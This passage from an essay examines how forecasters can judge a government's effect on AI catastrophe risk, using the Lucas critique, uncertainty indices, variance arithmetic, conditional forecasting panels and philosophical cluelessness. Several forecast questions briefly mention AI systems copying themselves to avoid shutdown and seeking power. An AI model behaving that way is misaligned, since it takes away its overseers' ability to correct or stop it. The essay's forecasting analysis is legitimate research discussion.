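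In his example, sellers can see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price goes up unexpectedly, it may be because customers want more of that product, in which case it pays to make more. It may also be because all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. Sellers can't tell which, so they compromise and produce a little more. The extra output is

y = θβ(P − P̄), with θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

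Here P is the logarithm of the general price level, P̄ is the level sellers expected, and β is how strongly they respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their own market. The variance of prices between markets is τ², and the variance of the general price level is σ², so θ is the share of an unexpected price change that sellers attribute to their own market.

If both variances are 1, θ is one half. If erratic policy raises σ² to 3, θ drops to one quarter, and the same surprise in prices produces half as much extra output. If inflation is high but everybody expects it, P equals P̄ and there is no extra output. An economist who measured the pattern in calmer years would mispredict output in both cases, however good the data were.

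The Lucas critique is that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and so do the patterns that any model of that behaviour relies on.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose companies have long told officials about dangerous faults in their models, and forecasters use the number of reports to judge how safe the models are. After the ban of June 2026, a company might fear that its next report would get a product taken offline. It might test more carefully, so that there are fewer faults, or keep quiet about the faults it finds. The number of reports could fall in both cases, and forecasters could no longer tell from it which had happened.

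A policy's effect also depends on how long people expect it to last. Lucas gives the example of a temporary income tax surcharge. Households know it will end, so they immediately spend a larger share of the income they have left. A company that expects the next president to revoke an order on AI testing has a similar reason not to reorganize its laboratories around that order. An order that is easy to reverse may therefore have less effect than a statute with the same wording, even while it is in force.

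People's responses to policy are even harder to forecast when a government is erratic. Lucas thought outsiders had some hope of forecasting how people would respond to a rule that everyone had discussed and understood. If a government instead makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn about the change only gradually, and it may look to them like random noise, so nobody can reliably forecast their response. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

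A good record on short-term questions does not solve the problem either. Economists in Lucas's day forecast the next few quarters well by repeatedly adjusting their models to recent errors. He argued that this success was no evidence that the same models could compare long-term policies. Likewise, someone who can predict what the Commerce Department will do next month may be unable to compare two presidencies well.

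The critique applies only where people react to policy, and some AI risk depends on technical facts that no president can change, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system. The critique is also limited to claims about prediction. Lucas said no theory ruled out officials getting better results by using their own judgement than by following fixed rules, but he thought nobody could show this from data.

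### Measuring uncertainty about policy

The best-known measure of uncertainty about government policy is Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*. It combines the number of newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy, the number of tax provisions due to expire, and how much professional forecasters disagree. The index rose from 95 in October 2024 to 161 in November and 229 in February 2025, Trump's first full month in office. It was still high a year later, at 267 in March 2026 and 212 in April. A related index that covers separate areas of policy reached 537 in April 2025, its highest since it began in 1985, according to CEIC's *United States Categorical Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*.

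These figures fit Murray's prediction but don't establish it. The first jump came in the month of the election, before Trump took office. Some of it might have happened even if Harris had won, which we can't check. Very short-term movements also mean little. In September 2026, the daily version from Baker and colleagues rose from 195 to 710 in two days and fell to 264 two days later. The peak fell on a holiday weekend, when newspapers may have had fewer articles to count.

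A larger problem is that the index measures economic policy. Businesses' worries about tariffs can raise it even if everyone knows what the government will do about AI. Researchers could build a version for AI. UU Finance's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Indices* explains that the versions for health care, trade and other areas add search terms to the basic search for articles on the economy, policy and uncertainty. An AI version would rise whenever journalists became more interested in AI, so it would work best alongside a direct measure, such as how much forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ.

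High uncertainty also doesn't have to do much damage. The IMF's *Even as Global Uncertainty Surges Economic Sentiment Remains Positive* (2025) used a different measure, which counts mentions of uncertainty near words about policy in reports on 71 countries. This measure had recently reached a record, yet sentiment about the economy was fairly upbeat, which the IMF attributed to better policies and more adaptable businesses. Qin (2026), at the Federal Reserve, examined the same puzzle for trade in *Why Has Global Trade Remained Resilient Despite High Trade Policy Uncertainty?*. But a wrong guess about a dangerous AI system might be much harder to recover from than a wrong guess about a tariff, after which an importer can find another supplier.

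### Where the uncertainty comes from

A standard formula in statistics, the law of total variance, can make the claim of rising uncertainty more precise. Variance is a measure of how spread out the possible values of something are, and its square root is the standard deviation. If R is the level of AI risk, then

Var(R) = E[Var(R | policy)] + Var(E[R | policy]).

In words, the total uncertainty about the level of risk is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the policy, plus the uncertainty from not knowing which policy we will get. E is the expected value, or average.

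Suppose a government is equally likely to choose strict rules, with an expected risk of 6%, or lax ones, with an expected risk of 14%. Even someone who knew the choice would be unsure how dangerous the technology was, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That uncertainty contributes 5², or 25, to the variance. Not knowing the policy adds 4², or 16, because each policy's expected risk is 4 points from the 10% average. The total variance is 41, so the standard deviation is 6.4 points.

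A steadier government might have two possible policies with expected risks of 9% and 11%. Its total variance is 25 + 1 = 26, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The average risk is 10% under both governments, but it is harder to predict the risk under the erratic one. The difference is smaller than one might expect from the contrast in policy, because most of the uncertainty is about the technology.

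The causes discussed above affect different parts of the formula. Fewer veto players and easier reversals widen the gap between the policies a government might choose. Companies may also react in unfamiliar ways (the Lucas critique), which adds to the uncertainty that remains once we know the policy. If the standard deviation of that remaining uncertainty rose from 5 to 6 points under the erratic government, the total variance would be 36 + 16 = 52, and the overall standard deviation would be 7.2 points.

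All this concerns the level of risk. In a single period, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the chance of it is 10% under either government. Some forecasters would prefer to report a range of probabilities when they are this unsure, but someone who needs a single number for one period should use the average.

### Whether more uncertainty means more risk

More uncertainty about the risk of catastrophe doesn't raise that risk over one period if the average stays the same. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, the same as if the risk were known to be 10%.

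Over several periods they come apart, in a direction that may seem surprising. Assume that a catastrophe can happen only once and that the risk in each period, which statisticians call the hazard, is fixed from the start. With a certain hazard of 10%, the chance of a catastrophe within four periods is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%.

If the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 18% throughout, the chance is

1 − ½(0.98⁴ + 0.82⁴) = 31.3%.

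The uncertain case is safer by about three percentage points. The two cases are equally dangerous in the first period, but each period without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the hazard was 2% all along. If a world reaches the fourth period without a catastrophe, its chance of one in that period is 7.9%, down from 10% in the first. The high hazard also adds less to the total risk than it otherwise would, because a world that has already suffered the catastrophe can't suffer it again.

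This result depends on the hazard staying fixed. If the hazard is redrawn each period, with 2% and 18% equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is 10% every period and the total returns to 34.4%. The benefit therefore comes from uncertainty about what a consistent government will be like. People who call Trump unpredictable usually mean that he keeps changing course, and that kind of uncertainty doesn't provide the benefit.

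Uncertainty can also raise the average risk. Let x be how hard a government pushes companies to develop AI quickly, from 0 to 1, and suppose the risk is x². A little pressure may only make companies work more efficiently, while a lot makes them skip essential tests, so each increase in pressure adds more danger than the one before. A government certain to choose x = 0.3 produces a risk of 9%. One equally likely to choose 0.1 or 0.5 pushes just as hard on average, but its risk is

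½(0.1² + 0.5²) = ½(1% + 25%) = 13%.

The extra four points are the variance of x, because the average of x² equals the square of the average plus the variance. More generally, when a curve bends upwards, spreading out the inputs raises the average result (Jensen's inequality).

Whether an erratic government is more dangerous depends partly on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured. There is reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at low levels of risk, since safety systems often have some slack and fail once it runs out. A forecaster who believes this should count unpredictability itself as a harm. But that requires estimating a net effect, which Murray declined to do.

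### When the current course is already bad

The curve can't bend upwards for ever, because risk can't exceed 100%. When the risk is already very high, it has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose the risk is 1 − (1 − x)², which rises steeply at first and then levels off. A government certain to choose x = 0.7 gives a risk of 91%. A government equally likely to choose 0.5 or 0.9 gives a risk of either 75% or 99%, an average of 87%, so variance here reduces the risk by four percentage points.

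An ice hockey team that is losing near the end of a match replaces its goaltender with an extra attacker for the same reason. This makes both teams more likely to score, but losing by two goals is hardly worse than losing by one. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly end in disaster on its present course may welcome an unpredictable president, while someone who thinks the present risk is 5% may dread the same president, even if the two agree completely about what the president is like.

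A bad starting point can also make change attractive, even without any special curve. Suppose current policy leaves the risk at 20%, and a new policy is equally likely to leave it at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. The average is 15%, so changing policy at random would lower the risk on average. The gain comes from the current policy being worse than most of the alternatives. Tsebelis calls it a tautology that people who dislike the status quo like change, and says he is surprised by how often people ignore it.

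Checks and balances make policy more predictable, but they preserve bad policies along with good ones. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's work on budget deficits in rich countries, which found that countries with many veto players tended to keep the deficit levels they already had, so Italy's stayed high and Switzerland's stayed low. Many veto players would help a country keep strict, sensible AI rules it already had, but they might prevent a country with hardly any rules from ever making them.

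Too little flexibility can be dangerous in a crisis even if policy was already good. *Institutions and Investors* (2003) studied the Asian economic crisis of 1997–98 and argued for a U-shaped relationship between the number of veto players and the risk that policy poses to investors. Policy is volatile and investors can't rely on promises when there are very few veto players, while the government can't adapt to changing circumstances when there are very many. *Social Polarization, Social Institutions, and Country Creditworthiness* describes the same trade-off for governments that borrow, since opposed veto players make a promise to repay more believable but make it harder to adjust after a shock. If AI policy works in a similar way, the safest amount of predictability is between the two extremes, but we can't tell where from evidence about investors and lenders.

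### Correcting a bad course

The ability to change policy is most valuable when a government uses it selectively. The table covers the same four periods as above, again with invented numbers. In the last two rows, the government can switch after the first period to a policy with a 10% hazard.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe over four periods |
|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 34.4% |
| 2% or 18%, fixed for all four periods | 31.3% |
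| 2% or 18%; the government keeps 2% but replaces 18% with 10% | 24.0% |
| 2% or 18%; the government replaces either with 10% | 34.4% |

Replacing only the bad policy cuts the risk by about seven percentage points compared with leaving policy fixed. Replacing both policies removes the whole advantage, because the government replaces a good policy as readily as a bad one. Taking two periods to replace the 18% policy raises the total risk from 24.0% to 26.6%.

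Presidents who revoke orders mainly because the other party issued them are closer to the last row than to the one above it. A policy that is easy to reverse lets a government correct mistakes, but it also lets the next government undo what worked. To correct selectively, officials also need to recognize a bad course before it ends in catastrophe. Even with a hazard of 18% per period, 82% of periods pass without disaster, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the course is good. Officials would have to rely on test results, reports of smaller accidents and other warnings, and be willing to act on them when the policy at fault is their own.

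## The view that forecasters should answer smaller conditional questions

No event can show whether a government raises or lowers AI risk overall, so some forecasters ask smaller questions, such as how likely a particular safety law is to pass and how much lower the risk would be if it did.

Events settle many of these smaller questions, so forecasters can build a track record. Smaller questions also make better use of specialists. A virologist may have no useful opinion on whether Trump or Harris was better for AI, but may know a lot about what an amateur could do in a laboratory. People who disagree can also find out where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the method, describes how a reader could keep the structure of another forecaster's model, put in different probabilities and see the result.

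### How the method works

The organisers first choose an event that could happen before the harm and that someone could clearly confirm. They then ask each forecaster how likely the event is, how likely the harm is if the event happens, and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. If C is the event and H is the harm, the overall risk is

P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C) + P(not C) × P(H|not C).

Suppose a safety law has a 30% chance of passing under one government and a 50% chance under another, and the risk of a catastrophe is 4% with the law and 6% without it. The overall risk is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 6% = 5.4% under the first government and 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 6% = 5.0% under the second. The gap of 0.4 percentage points equals the change in the law's chance of passing (20 points) multiplied by the difference in risk with and without the law (2 points). This comparison assumes that the two governments differ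 only in their effect on the law's chance of passing, and that the law itself causes the two-point difference in risk, which a conditional forecast doesn't guarantee.

Organisers of a forecasting panel usually report the median answer, because one extreme forecaster can hardly move it. To combine forecasts that depend on several events, they need a forecast for each combination of outcomes. Two yes-or-no events have four combinations, and four events have sixteen.

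### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in the development of leading AI systems. Aldred (2023) describes the workshop in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. The organisers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each. They turned the most important developments into questions about what governments and companies might do. About 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question.

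One group of questions was about AI agents that improve their own supporting software. The participants put the chance of this at 90% if the United States did not restrict language models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces, and at 67% if it did. But they gave only a 7% chance that the United States would adopt this restriction by 2027. A campaign that raised the 7% to 17% would therefore have cut the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points, even though the restriction itself would have cut it by 23. A single grade for American AI policy would not have distinguished a policy that wouldn't help from one that would help but probably wouldn't be adopted.

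Another policy, limiting computing power, could both lower and raise risk. Participants thought it would slow AI progress, but also raise the chance of having more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. More rivals could mean a more intense race. The group judged that the slowdown would probably matter more, but Aldred reports no estimate of how much risk either effect would add or remove. Even for one policy, participants had to weigh the opposing effects informally, much as the LessWrong volunteers did for a whole presidency.

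Some of the workshop's forecasts can now be checked. Participants gave a 15% chance that the government would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's order on AI safety required this in October 2023, five months after Aldred's post, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The unlikely event seems to have happened, though it's unclear from Aldred's summary whether a requirement that lapsed before 2026 should count. Participants also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then the leading model, by 2027. Developers of freely downloadable models matched it well before the deadline. Participants correctly doubted that an American or Chinese president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, giving chances of 8.5% and 5% respectively.

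A few outcomes like these can't show whether the group forecasts well. They also don't test the most useful pair of numbers, the 90% and the 67%. If the United States never restricts models from calling themselves, there will be no outcome to check the 67% against.

### Epidemics, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the method to biological weapons. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

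In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert's estimate was 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

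These figures are a rare direct comparison of two opposing channels. In the influenza scenario, more capable AI adds 0.95 points to the yearly risk and the safeguards take away 0.85. A government that sped up AI and enforced the safeguards would therefore raise this risk only slightly, while speeding up AI without doing anything else would make it about four times as high.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast now implied a risk of 1.5%.

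A later panel gave a much lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result. People may also change their minds less after an event than they predicted they would, perhaps because they had imagined it happening alongside many other changes.

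The second panel also forecast the results of an eight-week experiment in which 153 novices tried to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, including a few with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
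| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models did not detectably help, and the virus specialists made the worst forecasts. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

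This is roughly how supporters of small questions hope the method will work. The forecasters stated their expectations in advance, got the answer within months, and modestly changed their view of the larger risk in response. But the experiment used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026. The panel said it would raise its estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

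### Slow and rapid progress

The institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

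| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To turn this into a forecast about a government, we need to know how much the government changes the chance of rapid progress. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and a government raised the chance of the rapid one from 40% to 50%, it would add 0.8 percentage points to the risk by 2100 but only about 0.09 points by 2030. The 40% and 50% are invented, because the survey didn't ask how any particular president would affect the speed of AI.

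Forecasters who were optimistic about AI and those who were pessimistic agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to put protections in place before a larger one.

The same scenarios change other harms by different amounts. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Any total of these harms would again depend on the forecaster's values.

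Even adding probabilities can go wrong, because the same event may count as several harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but they overlap heavily. For example, one attack could involve a dangerous capability, a cyberattack and a weapon. The chance could therefore be far lower, and we can't work out how much lower from the separate answers.

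### Choosing which questions to ask

A panel can answer only so many questions, so the choice of questions matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find the questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of a distant risk. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. Each person named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate.

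The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each of the questions that made a shortlist. The researchers scored a question by how much a forecaster expected to learn from the answer:

value = P(C) × D(P(H|C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H|not C), P(H)).

D measures how far a new probability is from the old one. For a new probability *q* and an old one *p*, it is

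D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The researchers then divided this value by its maximum, the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. That maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where *p* is the forecaster's current estimate.

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster saw a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would stop a substantial number of people from voting, travelling, using their money or doing other basic things, and put the chance of extinction at 10% if that happened.

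1. If the event doesn't happen, the chance of extinction must be (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. D is 0.367 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't.
3. The value is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. The maximum is 0.00791, so the score is 0.00198 / 0.00791, or 25%.

If the same forecaster thought another event was 40% likely and would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.15%, that event would score only about 1%. The first event ranks far above the second, although it is 80 times less likely, because it would change the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk much more.

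The next table shows part of the superforecasters' ranking. Each figure is an average over the group, so the scores can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Event | Chance | Risk of extinction multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
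| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |

The ranking is fragile. The second event ranks where it does almost entirely because of the forecaster in the worked example, without whom its average score would be about 0.5%. The same person's answers to the same question two months earlier, in the one-minute round, gave a score of only 1.8%. None of the differences between the superforecasters' average scores was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues have better evidence for the method as a whole, since their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

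A question about whether the United States would limit computing power by 2050 scored only 0.13%, but the superforecasters could still have expected such limits to make AI safer. They might also have thought that a government would impose limits only if AI had turned out to be very dangerous. The two effects could cancel out and leave the estimate where it was.

Aldred noticed a similar problem in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, a shorter version of the study. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely with an early warning disaster as without one. Aldred agreed that a disaster would be a sign of more dangerous AI, but pointed out that it could also frighten governments into acting. Participants in the 2023 workshop had given a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster happened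 first, and 10% if it didn't. A conditional question about one event can therefore involve the same mixture of good and bad effects as a question about a president.

The researchers also tested how forecasters combine their answers to the smaller questions. Four high-scoring events multiplied the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9 on average. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 1,400, which would raise the group's average estimate from 0.25% to an impossible 350%. When the forecasters directly considered all sixteen combinations of the events happening or not, their answers implied that all four together would make extinction only 10.7 times as likely. The events overlap, so someone who has already learned of three of them learns less from the fourth.

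Working through the combinations may also have changed the forecasters' minds. Their average estimate of the overall risk was 0.94% in this exercise, mainly because two of the seven participants had raised theirs about fourfold. The researchers couldn't tell whether these increases came from thinking through the scenarios or from events in the months between the surveys.

### When the forecasters disagree

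Organisers can combine answers easily when forecasters roughly agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

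The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Forecasters could settle many such questions and still disagree widely.

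That result is fairly typical of adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects in various fields. The projects usually gave them a deeper understanding of the problem and seldom produced a clear winner.

Because of this gap, any combined figure depends heavily on the method used. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two groups' odds (1 to 4 and 1 to 832) and take the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. The first figure is about six times the second, and neither matches the median forecast of either group.

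Supporters of small questions can avoid some of this problem by combining estimates of a policy's proportional effect instead of estimates of total risk. Both groups might agree, for example, that a law would cut the risk by a tenth. But that cut would be 2 percentage points for the worried group and 0.012 for the sceptics, so a donor would pay about 170 times as much per point on the sceptics' figures. Giving the donor both answers is more useful than averaging them.

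The groups also disagree about which questions are worth asking. In the study of conditional trees, the superforecasters ranked the question about pathogens fourth of 13, and the experts ranked it twelfth. The experts' top question, whether the world would still lack a safe AGI in 2070, scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. A single list based on average scores would leave out questions that one group considers essential.

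Much of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was about timing. Both the worried participants and the sceptics thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Someone who expects it in 2450 has little reason to think a president who leaves office in 2029 will affect that change much.

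### What the questions may leave out

Critics of this approach worry that a government's most important effects may not be on anyone's list of events to forecast. A forecaster who compares two governments only by how they change the listed events treats every unlisted effect as zero. This is true even though the forecasts for a law passing and not passing together cover the total risk, including dangers unrelated to the law.

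Suppose one government would lower the risk by 0.5 points through a safety law and by 0.1 points through a treaty, but raise it by 0.2 points by speeding up AI. Together, these effects lower the risk by 0.4 points. If the same government were also more likely to abuse powerful AI systems, and this added 0.6 points, the risk would rise by 0.2 points overall. A forecaster who left out the risk of abuse would get the sign wrong even if the other three estimates were exactly right.

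This happened with a question in the ninth wave of the expert panel. Experts were asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system for safety reasons, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that one would do so by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the American government banned two Anthropic models. The ban was one of the most forceful things a government had yet done on the subject, but the question's wording excluded it because Anthropic had already released both models.

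Habits and institutions are even harder to put into questions. McCaslin and colleagues tried by asking whether American charitable donations would collapse, corruption would rise dramatically in the United States or Europe, or autocracy would spread around the world by 2050. Experts and superforecasters gave the question a score of about 0.25%. The LessWrong volunteers thought a lack of respect for democratic institutions was almost enough to disqualify a president. The low scores may mean that the health of institutions matters less for extinction than the volunteers believed, or that donations and corruption are poor measures of it.

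Interviews with experts can make the list of questions longer and better. One of the researchers compared the experts' 31 ideas about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with existing questions on forecasting platforms, and found that only two were already mostly or fully covered. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then put the question about extinction and four of the most informative indicators online for anyone to forecast.

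Organisers can also check for missing parts by asking forecasters to estimate a government's overall effect directly. If a forecaster's parts add up to a reduction of 0.4 points but their direct answer is an increase of 0.2, the organisers can ask what explains the 0.6-point difference. The forecaster may then name a channel that nobody had listed, or realise that the direct answer was based on little more than dislike of the president. But this check relies on an overall estimate that no event will ever settle, the kind that small questions were supposed to replace.

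## The view that the overall direction cannot be known

Some philosophers doubt that there is any basis for directly estimating a government's overall effect on AI risk. They accept that a government may raise or lower the risk, but they think people may be unable to tell which, however long they study the question.

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple kind, which she considers harmless, from a complex kind, which may not be.

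### Simple and complex cluelessness

Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and the people they pass, by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive different children as a result. Everything those children and their descendants do is a consequence of helping the old lady. Together, these consequences almost certainly matter more than the help.

The many effects of an action probably don't cancel out. If the effects are independent, equal in size, and each as likely to be good as bad, the average size of their total grows with the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 times the size of a single effect. So nobody can know whether helping an old lady will turn out better than walking past her.

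Greaves argues that this shouldn't affect the decision. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which walking past does, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The remote effects therefore don't change the difference in expected value between the two choices.

By the same reasoning, a forecaster can ignore many consequences of an election. A change of president affects which engineers meet at a conference, and one of those meetings might lead to a dangerous discovery, but this could happen just as easily under the other candidate. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues, however, that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

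In complex cases, we have some reason to think one choice will tend to have better remote consequences, some reason to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

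She says that large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, often have the same structure. A possible example from AI policy is restricting chip sales to a rival country, which may give the leading developers more time to be careful but may also make the rival less willing to agree on safeguards. Evidence about how developers use extra time is of little help in predicting how diplomats react to sanctions. Giving the two effects equal weight would assume that they are the same size, so it would not be neutral.

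### Whether anyone can know the sign of AI policy work

In June 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni set out a stronger version, called the unawareness argument, in *Cluelessness* (2026). *CFP*, the Effective Altruism Forum's call for essays criticizing the argument, explains its claim that we understand the distant effects of our actions too roughly to compare one action with another. For example, we can imagine "AI development goes badly", but that phrase covers an enormous number of different futures, most of which nobody has imagined in detail. If the argument is right, someone who cares equally about everyone, including people in the distant future, would have no justified view about which of two actions does more good.

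If this view is right, people who work on AI policy should sometimes discover that a project they thought was helpful was harmful. Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a public question-and-answer session, discussed whether this has happened. DiGiovanni had suggested, as a possible example, early efforts to warn people about artificial general intelligence, which presumably seemed good to those who made them. The worry is that the warnings also drew talented people and money into building it.

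Ben West replied that people had known about this danger for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it an "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered hearing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, did more harm than good for this reason. West thought people had known about the danger but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni answered that they had known about it only in general terms, not the specific ways it could happen, and so gave it too little weight.

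West's reply is some reason to think forecasters can list the main channels through which a government affects AI risk, but a weaker reason to think they can weigh those channels against each other. If people have known about an effect for 15 years and still disagree about whether it outweighs the benefits, they are in the position Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

The forecast's end date also matters. Another participant suggested that things nobody has thought of may cause little trouble over the next 10 to 50 years, even if they make the distant future impossible to assess. Someone could therefore accept the unawareness argument and still forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2032. They could use that forecast to judge whether a government makes a catastrophe by that date more likely, but not whether it improves the future as a whole. DiGiovanni also doubts that success with forecasts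 a few years ahead would carry over to the distant future, which limits what a good record on small questions can prove.

The call for essays received 76 entries. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that the judges saw promise in the winning approaches but did not significantly change their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is correct, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

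### Imprecise probabilities

Philosophers often describe complex cluelessness with imprecise probabilities. A forecaster ordinarily gives an event one probability, such as 30%. With imprecise probabilities, the forecaster keeps every probability the evidence allows, perhaps everything from 20% to 50%.

Suppose a forecaster compares two governments using several reasonable ways of weighing the channels. The first government's risk is 3 percentage points lower than the second's under one weighting, 1 point lower under another, and 2 points higher under a third. On a common rule, the forecaster should call a government safer only if its risk is lower on every defensible estimate. Neither government meets that condition here, so neither ranks above the other. If new evidence ruled out every estimate except those between 3 points lower and half a point lower, the first government would rank as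 safer, although the size of its advantage would still be very uncertain.

This is different from calling the governments equally safe. If they were equally safe, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the first government also adopts a measure that is certain to cut the risk by 0.1 points. The estimates now run from 3.1 points less risk to 1.9 points more, and the two governments are still unranked. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Most people would happily pick either pile, but they feel much less comfortable choosing when they can't tell which option is better.

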